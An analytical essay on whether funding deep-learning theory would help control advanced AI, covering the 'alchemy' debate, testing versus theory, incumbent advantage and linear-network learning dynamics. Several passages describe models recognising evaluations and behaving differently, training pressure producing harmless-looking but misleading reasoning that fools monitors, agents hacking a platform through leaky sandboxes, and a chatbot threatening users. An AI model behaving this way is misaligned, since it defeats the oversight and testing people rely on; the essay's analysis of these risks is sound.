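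In an interview with Stanford University, Surya Ganguli argues that the leading AI companies concentrate on performance, often without fully understanding how their systems work, and that the engineering is now far ahead of the science. He says developers try "a lot of ad hoc stuff" to give language models human values, and that it is not clear they have found the best way. The university adds that once researchers know how data, network design and the course of training interact, it will probably be easier to control the process by choosing the right data. Companies have little incentive and no obligation to share such knowledge, while the researchers in Ganguli's collaboration intend to publish everything they find.

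Hobbhahn thinks most projects in his agenda have a "defender's advantage", meaning that they help alignment more than capabilities. He would sometimes share results that do the opposite only with a small group of trusted peers. A university group that has promised to publish all its findings could not do this without breaking its promise, and nobody can always predict which projects will produce such results. Eva Silverstein hopes that understanding how networks learn will also lead to smaller, more efficient ones, which would make powerful models cheaper.

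### What the word "theory" covers

These authors differ in the kind of theory they want. In the older tradition, a theory of learning consists of theorems, like the guarantees that Dietterich describes. *Thoughts on Learning Mechanics*, a commentary on Simon and colleagues' proposal, traces this style to computer science and suggests that the field has paid too little attention to less rigorous models that explain real data. Belkin wants a theory of this less rigorous kind, as do Simon and colleagues. Hobbhahn would accept an even less formal theory, as long as its predictions were good.

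*Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* uses "theory" in another sense, to mean a foundational mathematical theory of alignment. Kosoy, a mathematician, describes researchers who began looking for one before the deep-learning boom, and so without assuming that AI systems would be neural networks. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues for making that assumption. If gradient descent produces future systems, a solution to alignment has to be a way of training them, and researchers can look for regularities in existing networks. But the resulting theory may be useless if some other method replaces deep learning.

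The kind of theory affects how much it could help a safety engineer. Simon and colleagues say that the emerging theory favours accurate predictions of the average case over rigorous bounds on the worst case. That is sensible for choosing a learning rate, but a model that does something disastrous once in a million conversations has almost the same average behaviour as one that never does. UK AISI's research agenda, *Learning Theory*, lists several ways a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely, such as when an adversary supplies a worst-case prompt. A physics-like theory could predict a model's average behaviour very accurately and still give little warning of such a prompt. A theorem might cover it, but theorists have found useful theorems about large networks much harder to prove.

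### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong case for theory is that nobody can reliably control advanced AI without a theory of learning, and the weak case is that a theory would make control easier or more reliable. Belkin makes the strong claim, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues come close to it, with the condition about shaping data. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's co-founder, leans the same way in the interview with Simon and Kunin, where he says that people with only a black-box understanding of a bridge can report only that it has not fallen down yet. UK AISI makes the weak claim when it says that measuring the factors that influence learning and turning them into "levers of control" would be a major boon to alignment. Hobbhahn is also closer to the weak claim, since he presents his agenda as one bet among several and does not want everyone in the field to work on it.

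| Premise | Strong claim | Weak claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests would miss some dangerous behaviour | Needed | Helpful |
| No other method, such as monitoring or restricting the system, would make up for this | Needed | Not needed |
| Even a partial theory would help people predict or prevent the behaviour | Not needed | Needed |
| Theory does more for safety than other uses of the same money | Not needed | Needed to justify a grant |

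The premise that no other method will be enough is the hardest to defend, because it covers every combination of training, monitoring and restriction, including those that nobody has tried. The fragility of today's safety training shows only that one current method is weak.

Even if the strong claim is true, it does not by itself justify a grant, because a theory could be necessary for control and also out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may quite plausibly be intractable, though they hope otherwise and note that science has overcome seemingly impossible obstacles before. If the theory is both necessary and unattainable, the sensible conclusion is that nobody should build the systems that need it, and funding more theorists would not change that.

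The weak claim is easier to defend if theory only partly succeeds. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time, but in the near term they hope that understanding the basic building blocks will be useful without one. An engineer who could predict only one kind of shortcut, as in the toy example, would still be better off than one who could predict none. But almost any research on AI systems might help a little with control, so an advocate of the weak claim has to show that theory helps more than monitoring tools or interpretability research that the same money could fund.

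*SLT for AI Safety*, which makes the case for singular learning theory, takes a position between the two. It argues that past a certain level of capability, further progress on safety "may require" progress on the fundamental questions. This is consistent with developers having managed so far without much theory, but it is hard to refute, because any success without theory can be counted as below the threshold. An advocate would need to say in advance where the threshold lies. Hobbhahn's argument suggests putting it at the point where a model can detect that it is being tested and has a reason to behave differently when it isn't. Beyond that point, good test results are weak evidence of safety, and developers without a theory would have to rely on monitoring, restrictions and whatever they could find by looking inside the model.

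## The case that building and testing are enough

Critics of theory funding think developers can make AI safe the same way they made it capable, by building systems, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. They make four claims: engineering succeeds before theory does, decades of theory have produced little of use, theory describes networks at the wrong level, and the field already has enough people. Any one of these could be true even if the others are false.

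### Engineering before theory

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper he wrote with Ben Recht. Synced (2017) reported that he told the audience machine learning had "become alchemy". According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that they understood very poorly.

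Yann LeCun, who was then at Facebook and later shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, objected within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the charge insulting and wrong. He wrote that the telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He argued that this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice.

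LeCun also thought the demand for theory had already done damage. Nobody could guarantee that training a neural network would converge on a solution, so researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, even though the networks worked. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

This is a good warning against funding only the methods that theorists can analyse. It is a weaker argument against funding theory, and LeCun did not use it that way. He told Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning if he was unhappy with it, and was organising a workshop to interest mathematicians in the subject. He went further in a 2018 *Science* article excerpted by MindBlog (2018), where he worried that moving too much effort towards core understanding could slow innovation. Someone who funds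 theory for safety might not see slower innovation as a drawback.

Rahimi and Recht were not asking for more theorems either. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that mathematics for its own sake would not help, and that newcomers needed simple experiments and simple theorems to learn from. Recht (2017) explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that by rigour they mostly meant better experiments. They had found cases where just changing the order in which a computer adds up numbers made gradient descent reach a very different solution. They also pointed out that engineers adjust their networks until the usual optimisers can train them, so a faster optimiser may fit the training data better but do worse on new data.

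The two sides were therefore closer than the word "alchemy" suggests. Besides scoring a model on a benchmark to see whether it works, researchers can change one thing at a time, which can show why it works. Such controlled experiments are a large part of what Hobbhahn and Simon et al. want to do, so a critic who says "just build and test" may already support some of their programme.

People also draw the opposite lesson from the same kind of history. At CBMM's 2020 panel *Is the theory of Deep Learning relevant to applications?*, the MIT theorist Tomaso Poggio recalled that Alessandro Volta published his battery in 1800 and engineers went on to build telegraphs, generators and motors, all without understanding electricity. James Clerk Maxwell's theory came about 60 years after the battery, and Poggio credits it with much of what followed, including radio. On this view, theory arrives late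 but is still worth funding. In VentureBeat's *Even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever calls deep learning alchemy*, another critic, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, disputes LeCun's history itself, arguing that earlier engineers built on natural science they understood, so they could scale up a dam, for instance, and still know how it would behave. Whichever account is right, LeCun's list is about whether inventions worked before theory arrived, and inventions that work can still kill people for years.

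LeCun's position on using theory in design has since shifted. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, complain that a lack of theory has led to ad-hoc research on a method LeCun favours, in which a network learns to predict its own internal representation of one view of a picture from another view. The network can make this prediction trivial by giving every picture the same representation. Engineers had been preventing this with a collection of tricks, an approach Balestriero and LeCun liken to Whac-A-Mole. They proved which statistical distribution the representations should follow and replaced the tricks with a single penalty that takes about 50 lines of code.

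LeCun still reasons about safety as an engineer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain an agent. If he is right, competent cybersecurity would have prevented the incident without any theory of learning. Sandboxes help less when an agent's job requires access to the internet or a company's own systems, because the agent can't be isolated from the systems it needs to use.

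### Little to show for decades of work

*Quick Paper Review*, a 2026 review of the manifesto by Simon and colleagues, argues that deep-learning theory has not been useful. The reviewer thinks the field has mainly produced more theory, which explains known phenomena after the fact. The one notable exception is a set of rules for adjusting hyperparameters as networks grow, and the reviewer says people could have found those by experiment or with a toy model. Engineers told the reviewer that such academic theories had not helped them with large language models. The reviewer also says that all but three or four research groups in the independent AI safety community gave up on a theory of deep learning long ago.

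Some theorists have similar doubts. Lorenzo Rosasco, who had worked on learning theory for about 15 years, told the 2020 panel that theory once informed the design of algorithms because the popular methods were simple enough to analyse. He was not sure that deep-learning theory was useful for deep learning, or that he would advise practitioners to read it. Hobbhahn lists slow progress among the reasons to reject his own agenda.

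Simon and colleagues reply that the practical success of deep learning is recent and has given theorists new things to explain. Some regularities, such as the tendency of different large models to form similar representations, became visible only in the last few years. The field has also attracted physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop. These are fair reasons not to treat past failure as decisive. But theorists could have made the same appeal for patience after any earlier decade of failure, and a science that needs several more decades is of little use to someone who wants to control the systems companies are building now.

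They also argue that partial theories are already useful, citing scaling laws, hyperparameter rules, new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's outputs to its training data. These examples are better evidence that theory is useful than that it deserves safety funding. Most of them help companies train better or cheaper models, and nobody has yet derived the scaling laws from first principles. Tracing outputs to data has the clearest use for safety, since developers might use it to find which training examples led a model to misbehave.

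The reviewer's comparison with interpretability is harder to answer. A network can store more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, which researchers call superposition. They studied this in very small networks and used what they learned to build tools that separate the features. At least one leading AI company uses such tools in production, and the reviewer thinks this work has arguably been more productive than all of deep-learning theory. But the small-network model of superposition is itself a general, testable explanation of what networks come to represent. If it counts as theory, the comparison is a reason for funders to prefer simple theory tied to experiments over elaborate mathematics, which is roughly what Rahimi and Recht asked for.

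One commenter on the review argued that sophisticated theories of training have had so much trouble explaining large models that the missing complexity probably lies in the data. The reviewer replied that a 2016 experiment had already shown that no explanation of generalization could ignore the data, because networks that generalize well from real labels can also memorise randomly assigned ones. The reviewer also saw no reason to expect a theory of data to be more useful in practice.

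Some safety researchers doubt that anyone will prove a usable theorem about AI safety, because attempts to advance machine learning by proving theorems have largely failed. The field has advanced because people picked a measure of performance and tried things until the score improved. These researchers accept that a usable theorem would give firmer assurance than experiments can.

Methods that people could analyse lost, however, because other methods scored higher. A developer who cared enough about safety might accept a lower score in return for a guarantee, though a company competing with others will be reluctant to do so. In any case, the argument is about proofs, and Belkin, Hobbhahn, and Simon and colleagues would all be content with less formal theories that predict well.

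### The wrong level of description

A safety engineer wants to know whether a model will deceive its users, but a theory of learning rates and loss curves contains no concept of deception. LeCun described the general problem in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation about AI and science. He said that quantum field theory could in principle describe two people talking, but the calculation would be hopeless, so we use psychology instead. In his view, a branch of science is defined by the level of abstraction at which it works.

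Simon and colleagues agree that high-level behaviour matters and expect research to be needed at every level. They argue that finding the right basic objects lets people ask better practical questions, as the discovery of atoms did throughout science. They also cite electromagnetism, which makes radiological tools possible. A radiologist needs a machine that depends on Maxwell's equations to see a tumour, even though nobody deduces the tumour from the equations. A theory of training might similarly improve the tools interpretability researchers use to look for deception.

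This reply's weak point is that the instruments have to come from somewhere in between. Simon and colleagues look to interpretability for them, but describe it as still largely qualitative. *Quick Paper Review* also points out that learning mechanics does not aim to work out the algorithm inside a particular network, so it could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one.

LeCun's example of a good abstraction is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which predicts the pressure of a gas without information about where its molecules are. A scaling law similarly predicts a network's loss without information about individual weights. But a commenter on the review observes that while almost any dilute collection of molecules behaves like a gas, the strength of a piece of metal can depend on its details. Deception may be more like a crack in metal than like the pressure of a gas. If two training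 runs differ only in their random seed and only one produces a deceptive model, a theory of averages cannot identify which.

A theory that gave the odds of deception for a given training method could still be useful. An engineer who knows how often a design cracks, and under what loads, can choose a better design and decide how often to inspect the parts. The theory would help in the same way, though somebody would still have to inspect each model.

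### Enough people already

Hobbhahn acknowledges that academics and companies already study many of the questions in his agenda, so it is not clear that people worried about safety should spend their time on them. Companies have a direct interest in knowing how to set hyperparameters, and the public science programmes mostly study why deep learning works so well. A grant should be judged by its additionality, meaning what happens only because of it, and a donor who adds to either effort may pay for work that would have happened anyway.

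An advocate of funding theory can answer that a crowded field may still neglect particular questions. Knowing whether fine-tuning gives a model the intended goal or only a crude substitute has less obvious commercial value than knowing the best learning rate, and a safety funder can pay for work on that question alone. The crowded field also helps, because the funder can redirect researchers who already have the skills instead of training new ones. This answer works only if the funder is selective, since a general grant for deep-learning theory would probably fund more of what the field already does.

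Hobbhahn also suggests a cheaper option, which is to pay people to read existing academic papers, explain what they mean for safety and propose further research. Academics study many phenomena that may bear on safety, but their papers rarely discuss the implications. He thinks this work could occupy several people full time. It would make theory that other funders have already paid for more useful for safety.

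### The pragmatic alternative

Developers without a theory rely mainly on evaluation, monitoring and selective use of interpretability. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a protected network. Alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, for instance by using a honeypot, which gives the model what looks like an unobserved opportunity to misbehave. People or other AI systems continue to monitor the model after release. They read its actions, and often its written reasoning, and step in if something looks wrong.

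Simon and colleagues describe a recent split in interpretability research between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. With the cat-and-dog network, a pragmatic researcher might find the feature that tracks brightness, suppress it and check whether the score on dark dogs and bright cats improves. The researcher would not need to know why training produced that feature, or whether another network would have it.

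This approach works on existing models, gives results in days or weeks, and uses several methods that can each catch some of what the others miss. A monitor may flag behaviour that never appeared in testing, and a tool that reads internal features may detect something missing from the model's written reasoning. Developers also do not need to foresee every failure, as long as failures show up while they are still small enough to correct. That is true of most software, but it would not be true of a capable system that hid its intentions until it could do serious damage.

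### How testing did in 2026

Tests change what companies do. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that after internal evaluations, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its next model. The company expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, with stronger protections, and confirmed that it had reached the critical level. The testers needed no theory of learning, because a model that can find unknown security flaws will usually do so when asked.

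Alignment is harder to test. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to weigh such results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

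Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined whether the company's tests justified this claim. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion, though the risk may well have been as low as Anthropic said.

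A developer can also argue that a model is safe because it is not yet capable of serious harm, but that argument stops working as models improve. Evaluators can often show that a model is unable to do something, but once it is able, they have to show that it won't, and testing is weakest at that. GPT-6 Astra has already passed this point in hacking. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

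How much a passed alignment test should reassure a developer depends on how often the test catches dangerous models. The developer can't tell this from the pass itself. Suppose that one model in five is dangerously misaligned and that the tests never fail a sound one. If the tests catch 90% of the dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If they catch only 20%, the chance is about 17%, only slightly below the 20% chance before testing.

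Even without a theory, developers can estimate what share of faults testing catches. They can deliberately train faults into some models and check whether testers who haven't been told about the faults find them. The estimate is reliable only if the planted faults resemble accidental ones, and a theory of how faults form could help show whether they do. But theorists can check their work only on models with known faults, so for now they have much the same problem.

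Other weaknesses have simpler remedies. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three possible routes to catastrophe, along with automated research and chemical or biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists lapses that include unrestricted agents running unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour. Better procedures could prevent both. The commentary also says that Anthropic exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training, which is a less straightforward problem. Monitors read that reasoning to learn what a model intends, and if graders reward reasoning that looks harmless, training may teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning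 regardless of what it is going to do. A developer who wants to rely on such a monitor therefore needs to know how much grading pressure makes the reasoning misleading, which is a question about how training changes a model.

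## The case that theory funding helps the leading companies most

Someone can accept that developers need to understand how training changes a model and still oppose paying for theory, because the leading companies may gain the most from it. The complaint that such funding "serves incumbents" can mean three different things:

- Anyone can read published theory, but only companies with vast computing power can use it at scale, so public money subsidises them.
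- Better understanding makes training more efficient, which brings dangerous systems sooner.
- A distant research programme gives companies and governments an excuse to put off binding rules.

Subsidizing a company's research is easy to confuse with speeding it up. If the company's own team would have found a result within months, funding outside researchers who find it first saves the company some money but hardly changes when dangerous systems arrive. If nobody would have found the result for years, the funding could bring those systems forward considerably.

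The best-known versions of these arguments are about AI research in general, public computing or interpretability, so they need some adapting to apply to deep-learning theory.

### Public money as a subsidy

Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argues that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few companies rather than from scientific breakthroughs. Because modern AI depends on those companies' resources, she argues, they have influence over the universities that want to study it. She compares this to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. Her argument is about AI research in general.

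The National AI Research Resource is a US plan to give academic researchers shared computing power and data. AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) told the plan's task force that, for years to come, the government could only license this infrastructure from the large technology companies whose dominance it said it wanted to challenge. They pointed out that John Etchemendy, a Stanford supporter of the plan, had called building a public supercomputer centre a huge mistake because it would soon be obsolete. They wanted the money to go instead to neglected research on AI's effects on society. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot anyway. In Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), AI Now's co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, was still sceptical of its goals.

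Their argument applies only weakly to theory. Much of a computing grant may go straight to a cloud company, but a theory grant mostly pays people, and Simon and colleagues tell newcomers that experiments in the field are cheap and quick. The leading companies would gain mainly by using the results for free and hiring the people who produced them.

How far a free result widens the companies' lead depends on the kind of result. Take a simple scaling law,

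loss = *a* × *C*^(−α)

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *a* and α are constants. (This ignores the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes.) Suppose that a company has 10,000 times as much computing power as a university group, and that α is 0.05. The company's loss is then 37% lower than the group's.

Now suppose that a theorist publishes a way to reach any given loss with 20% less computing. If the company and the group spend as much as before, both losses fall by about 1%, and the company's is still 37% lower. If they keep their losses the same instead, the company saves $200 million of its $1 billion and the group saves $20,000 of its $100,000. A result that raised α to 0.06 would widen the company's lead in performance, because extra computing power reduces loss more when the exponent is higher. The company's loss would then be 42% lower than the group's.

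Theorists cannot yet derive α from first principles. Simon and colleagues ask which measurements of the data, the network's design and the optimiser are needed to predict α. The answer would help anyone who wanted to raise α, so the worry about incumbents seems justified for this problem.

### Who does the work, and who hires them

Academics and non-profits appear to publish much of the theory. The learning mechanics paper has 14 authors. Jamie Simon lists Berkeley and Imbue, and the other 13 list only universities and non-profit institutes. But the group is self-selected, and most of its members had just finished their doctorates. Theorists inside the leading companies also may not be free to publish what they know.

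Funding counts are available for AI research more broadly, but not for theory alone. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines which funders researchers thanked in papers at ten leading AI conferences. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10% of the papers and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. In machine learning, the category closest to theory, companies funded 10% and public or non-profit bodies funded 36%, while 53% of papers named no funder.

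*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) cites a much higher figure from Birhane and colleagues, who found that the share of papers with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. The gap is probably due to method. Employees rarely thank their own employer for a grant, so counts based on acknowledgements leave out most of the research that companies do themselves. Birhane and colleagues studied 100 especially influential papers, which are more likely than average to come from companies. A simple count falls in between. Google researchers alone co-authored 167 of the 1,428 papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, or 12%.

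Theory funding may help the leading companies more through the people it trains than through the papers it produces. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues report that 21% of new PhDs in AI-related fields at US and Canadian universities went to industry in 2004, and 70% in 2020. "Industry" includes many employers besides the few leading companies, and theorists may differ from other PhDs. But if theorists followed the same pattern, seven of every ten trained on a grant would go to companies, and no rule about open publication would prevent that. Hobbhahn sees a benefit in drawing more academics into this research, because people who come for the technical questions may start to take safety seriously. Some of them might then bring that concern to a company.

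### Whether theory makes AI harder to monopolise

Imbue reaches the opposite conclusion to the critics. Its chief executive, Kanjun Qiu, says the company funds this work because a theory would be a tool for the "democratization of power". Imbue expects predictable engineering to make AI systems easier to build openly and "harder to monopolize". The company paid for the retreat where the learning mechanics paper began. It builds open tools, so it would benefit if the leading companies' advantage shrank.

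One reason to believe Imbue is that theory can substitute for money. In the Imbue interview, Simon remarked that nobody can build the Golden Gate Bridge ten times to see which one stands up, and Josh Albrecht replied, "Unless you raise enough money." A small company can't afford to find good settings by trying many of them on large models, as a rich one can, so it needs a rule that gives the answer in advance.

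Published theory is most likely to narrow the gap between the leading companies and their competitors when the leaders already know it. If an academic publishes something that the leaders' hyperparameter teams worked out privately, only their competitors learn anything new. But this also lets more developers build powerful models, which would worry someone who thinks the models themselves are dangerous.

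Anyone can use the published rules for transferring hyperparameters from small models to large ones, but whoever trains the largest models saves the most by using these rules. There is little evidence about how often small or open developers use published theory, though Simon did present the original paper on these rules to Imbue's journal club when he joined.

Surya Ganguli's case for open science is mainly about knowledge. He told Stanford University that companies are putting up "walls of secrecy" around frontier AI. His collaboration's open publications would help outsiders check what companies claim about their models, but may do little to change who can build them. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024), in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, conclude that openness allows some oversight and experimentation but does not by itself disturb the concentration of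 power in AI. They were writing about openly released AI systems, but a published theorem does even less than a released model to supply the computing power, data and labour that outsiders lack.

### Faster progress for everyone

The worry about speed applies whichever companies benefit. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction from AI, supports interpretability research. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he argues that researchers should stop publishing if they come to understand AI well enough to advance its capabilities significantly. He guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field ever succeeded enough to matter, researchers would find serious capability improvements before they made anyone safe.

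His argument was about interpretability, but it applies at least as well to deep-learning theory, because one of that field's stated goals is to make training more efficient. Simon and colleagues hope to get better performance from the same data and computing power. Daniel Kunin said in the Imbue interview that predicting scaling exponents would be "a huge win for developing more powerful systems".

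Understanding AI systems better has contributed to capabilities in at least one case. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a language model design whose creators drew on interpretability findings. The case study judges that H3 was unlikely to become the leading design or to bring powerful AI much closer, but takes it as a sign that understanding systems better also makes them more capable. A commenter on the case study thought H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. That seems right, because a single design is weak evidence of how often this happens or how much it matters.

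Secrecy also has drawbacks. One commenter replied to Soares that interpretability is partly a set of software tools, which improve because thousands of people use and fix them. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their own models. This argument is less persuasive for theory, because a small group can develop a mathematical insight in private more easily than a widely used software package. But theorists also need outsiders to find their mistakes and test whether their results hold on other networks.

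Hobbhahn thinks his agenda favours alignment over capabilities, which is one answer to the worry. But this is an impression he doesn't support with measurements, and it applies to questions he chose with safety in mind. He leaves out the optimiser question, which is among Simon and colleagues' ten open directions. A general grant for deep-learning theory would therefore not have the advantage Hobbhahn claims for his agenda.

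Advocates who argue that public theory grants are too small to speed up AI, because companies spend far more, also have to explain why the grants would be large enough to help control it. They can answer that a few more academics add little to the companies' own work on efficiency but could make a large difference on a neglected safety question, if the grant funds work on one.

### Research as a reason to wait

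In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that calls for more evidence can delay regulation long after a country needs it. They describe how industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change promoted biased science and insisted that the evidence was too weak to act on. The problem is worse when companies hold the evidence. For instance, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023.

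Casper and colleagues also object to undisclosed interests. Five of the 17 academics who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company affiliations that the article did not mention, and a later note said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Casper and colleagues accept that people support evidence-based policy for various reasons, and that quotations can mislead when taken out of context.

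The politicians, investors and academics they quote want evidence of harm, or of how much risk AI adds, before governments pass strict rules. None of them asks to wait for a theory of learning, but a company's lobbyist could still use theory to argue for delay. The lobbyist could quote Simon and colleagues' point that a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can describe it clearly, add that the researchers expect their open problems to take about a decade, and leave out their view that some regulation will probably be necessary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses the importance of early opportunities to make policy, which a government would miss if it waited ten years for better concepts.

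However, if advocates of theory are right that nobody can reliably control advanced AI without a theory, and the theory is a decade away, that is a reason for stricter limits in the meantime.

The tobacco comparison also supports some kinds of theory funding. The California report says that suppressing independent research on tobacco limited consumers' choices and weakened state-level efforts to protect them, which suggests that independent researchers were part of the remedy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed US rules for AI, discusses "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply. It finds that commenters from universities, government and civil society cite more research and law than others do. Academic theorists who do not depend on a company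 for money could help a regulator judge that company's technical claims.

Many of them may depend on company money indirectly. Several AI companies, including OpenAI, help pay for the UK's Alignment Project. In the government's announcement, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said that the hardest problems need independent teams testing different approaches, and that the scheme complements the company's internal work. That may well be sincere, but the companies also get public praise from ministers and research they can use, and they help fund a scheme led by an institute that tests their models.

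There is no sign that the companies choose the projects. The government lists only one of the seven advisory board members as a company employee, Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind, which is not a named backer. It lists another member, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Schemes like this make company influence harder to trace, because a researcher would probably thank the public institute, and the grant would then be classed as public money in a count like Gnewuch and Ruas's.

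### Conditions on a grant

A funder could attach conditions to its grants to meet these objections, but each condition has a cost.

| Condition | Objection it addresses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish all results and code | Companies keep useful knowledge to themselves | Efficiency gains reach every developer, including the leaders |
| Provide public computing power | Only large companies can use the results at scale | The money may go to those companies, and more groups can build powerful models |
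| Review results before publication | Theory speeds up dangerous systems | Small developers and outside critics have to wait |
| Refuse company money and set dates for results that regulators can use | Research becomes an excuse for delay | There is less money, and deadlines favour modest projects |

Open publication and prior review are the hardest to reconcile. Soares would like a network of people from different organisations who share their findings freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. If the network includes company researchers, the leading companies hear about results before anyone else, and the public has to trust them to keep the promise. If it excludes company researchers, it loses many of the people who could tell whether a result would work on a large model.

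A funder could limit the damage by publishing everything by default, reviewing only results that promise a large gain in training efficiency, and capping any delay at, say, six months. The reviewers would still have to guess whether a method that works on small networks would also work on large ones, because few people outside the companies can afford to test it.

Public computing power would let more outsiders run such tests. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI* suggests opening up machines that universities, regional facilities and national laboratories already have. This would partly answer AI Now's objection, since less money would go to cloud companies. However, existing machines may be too small to test a theory of the largest models. Opening them up also would not ease the worry about speed, because a group that can check whether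 a theory holds for large models can also check whether the theory makes them cheaper to train.

Grant conditions are least effective against delay, because a university cannot commit a legislature to anything. A government that funds theory could at the same time require companies by law to disclose more about their models. Casper and colleagues favour such rules, which help people find and study risks. The disclosures would also give theorists better data.

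A funder may avoid more of these conflicts by choosing research questions carefully than by placing any condition on publication. A study of whether fine-tuning gives a model the intended goal or a crude substitute is less likely than a study of optimisers to make training cheaper, so the funder would have less reason to restrict its publication. But the funder would have to leave some of the field's most exciting problems, including scaling exponents, to the science agencies and the companies.

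## How much theory explains about the way networks learn concepts

Advocates and critics of theory funding mostly agree that theory lags far behind practice, though "far" and even "decades" are ambiguous. Theorists can calculate exactly how a few simple networks learn, including which distinctions the networks learn first. They cannot do this for a language model, and the result of a simple fine-tuning experiment in 2025 surprised experts.

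### An exact solution for a simple network

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks. These networks have no nonlinear function between layers, so they can compute only what a single layer could, and would be very bad at telling cats from dogs. Their learning is still complicated, because the weights in one layer multiply the weights in the next.

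One experiment used data on 32 items, each with 1,000 properties, generated by a branching process like a family tree. Items on nearby branches share most of their properties, just as two birds have more in common than a bird and an oak. The strongest pattern in such data separates the broadest groups, and weaker patterns separate finer ones. A pattern's strength, *s*, measures how much the pattern contributes to the correlation between the network's inputs and the correct outputs.

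Let *a* be the amount of a pattern that the network has learned so far, starting near 0 and ending at *s*. With two layers of weights, *a* is the product of one weight from each layer. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other weight and to what remains to be learned, *s* − *a*. If the two weights start out equal, this gives

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

where *t* is training time, in units that depend on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because *a* is tiny, and slow at the end because little remains to learn. Solving the equation shows that the network has learned half the pattern at time

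*t* = ln(*s*/*a*₀ − 1) / (2*s*)

where *a*₀ is the starting value of *a*. If *a*₀ is 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 at time 1.04 and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45.

| Time | Strong pattern (*s* = 4) learned | Weak pattern (*s* = 1) learned | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 17.0 |
| 1.04 | 50% | 1% | 5.0 |
| 1.5 | 98% | 2% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 100% | 5% | 0.90 |
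| 3.45 | 100% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.00 |

The network therefore learns in steps. Its error drops steeply while it learns the strong pattern, hardly changes between times 1.5 and 2, and then drops again. The steps occur because the network has two layers whose weights multiply. A network with only one layer of weights would follow d*a*/d*t* = *s* − *a* and reach the halfway point for both patterns at time 0.69.

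Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was a good approximation for linear networks that started from small random weights. It was also a good approximation for a nonlinear network on the same task, though they warned that this match probably depended on the problem. The survey *Neural networks* (2023) notes that linear networks also reproduce several findings from child psychology, such as children learning broad categories before narrow ones.

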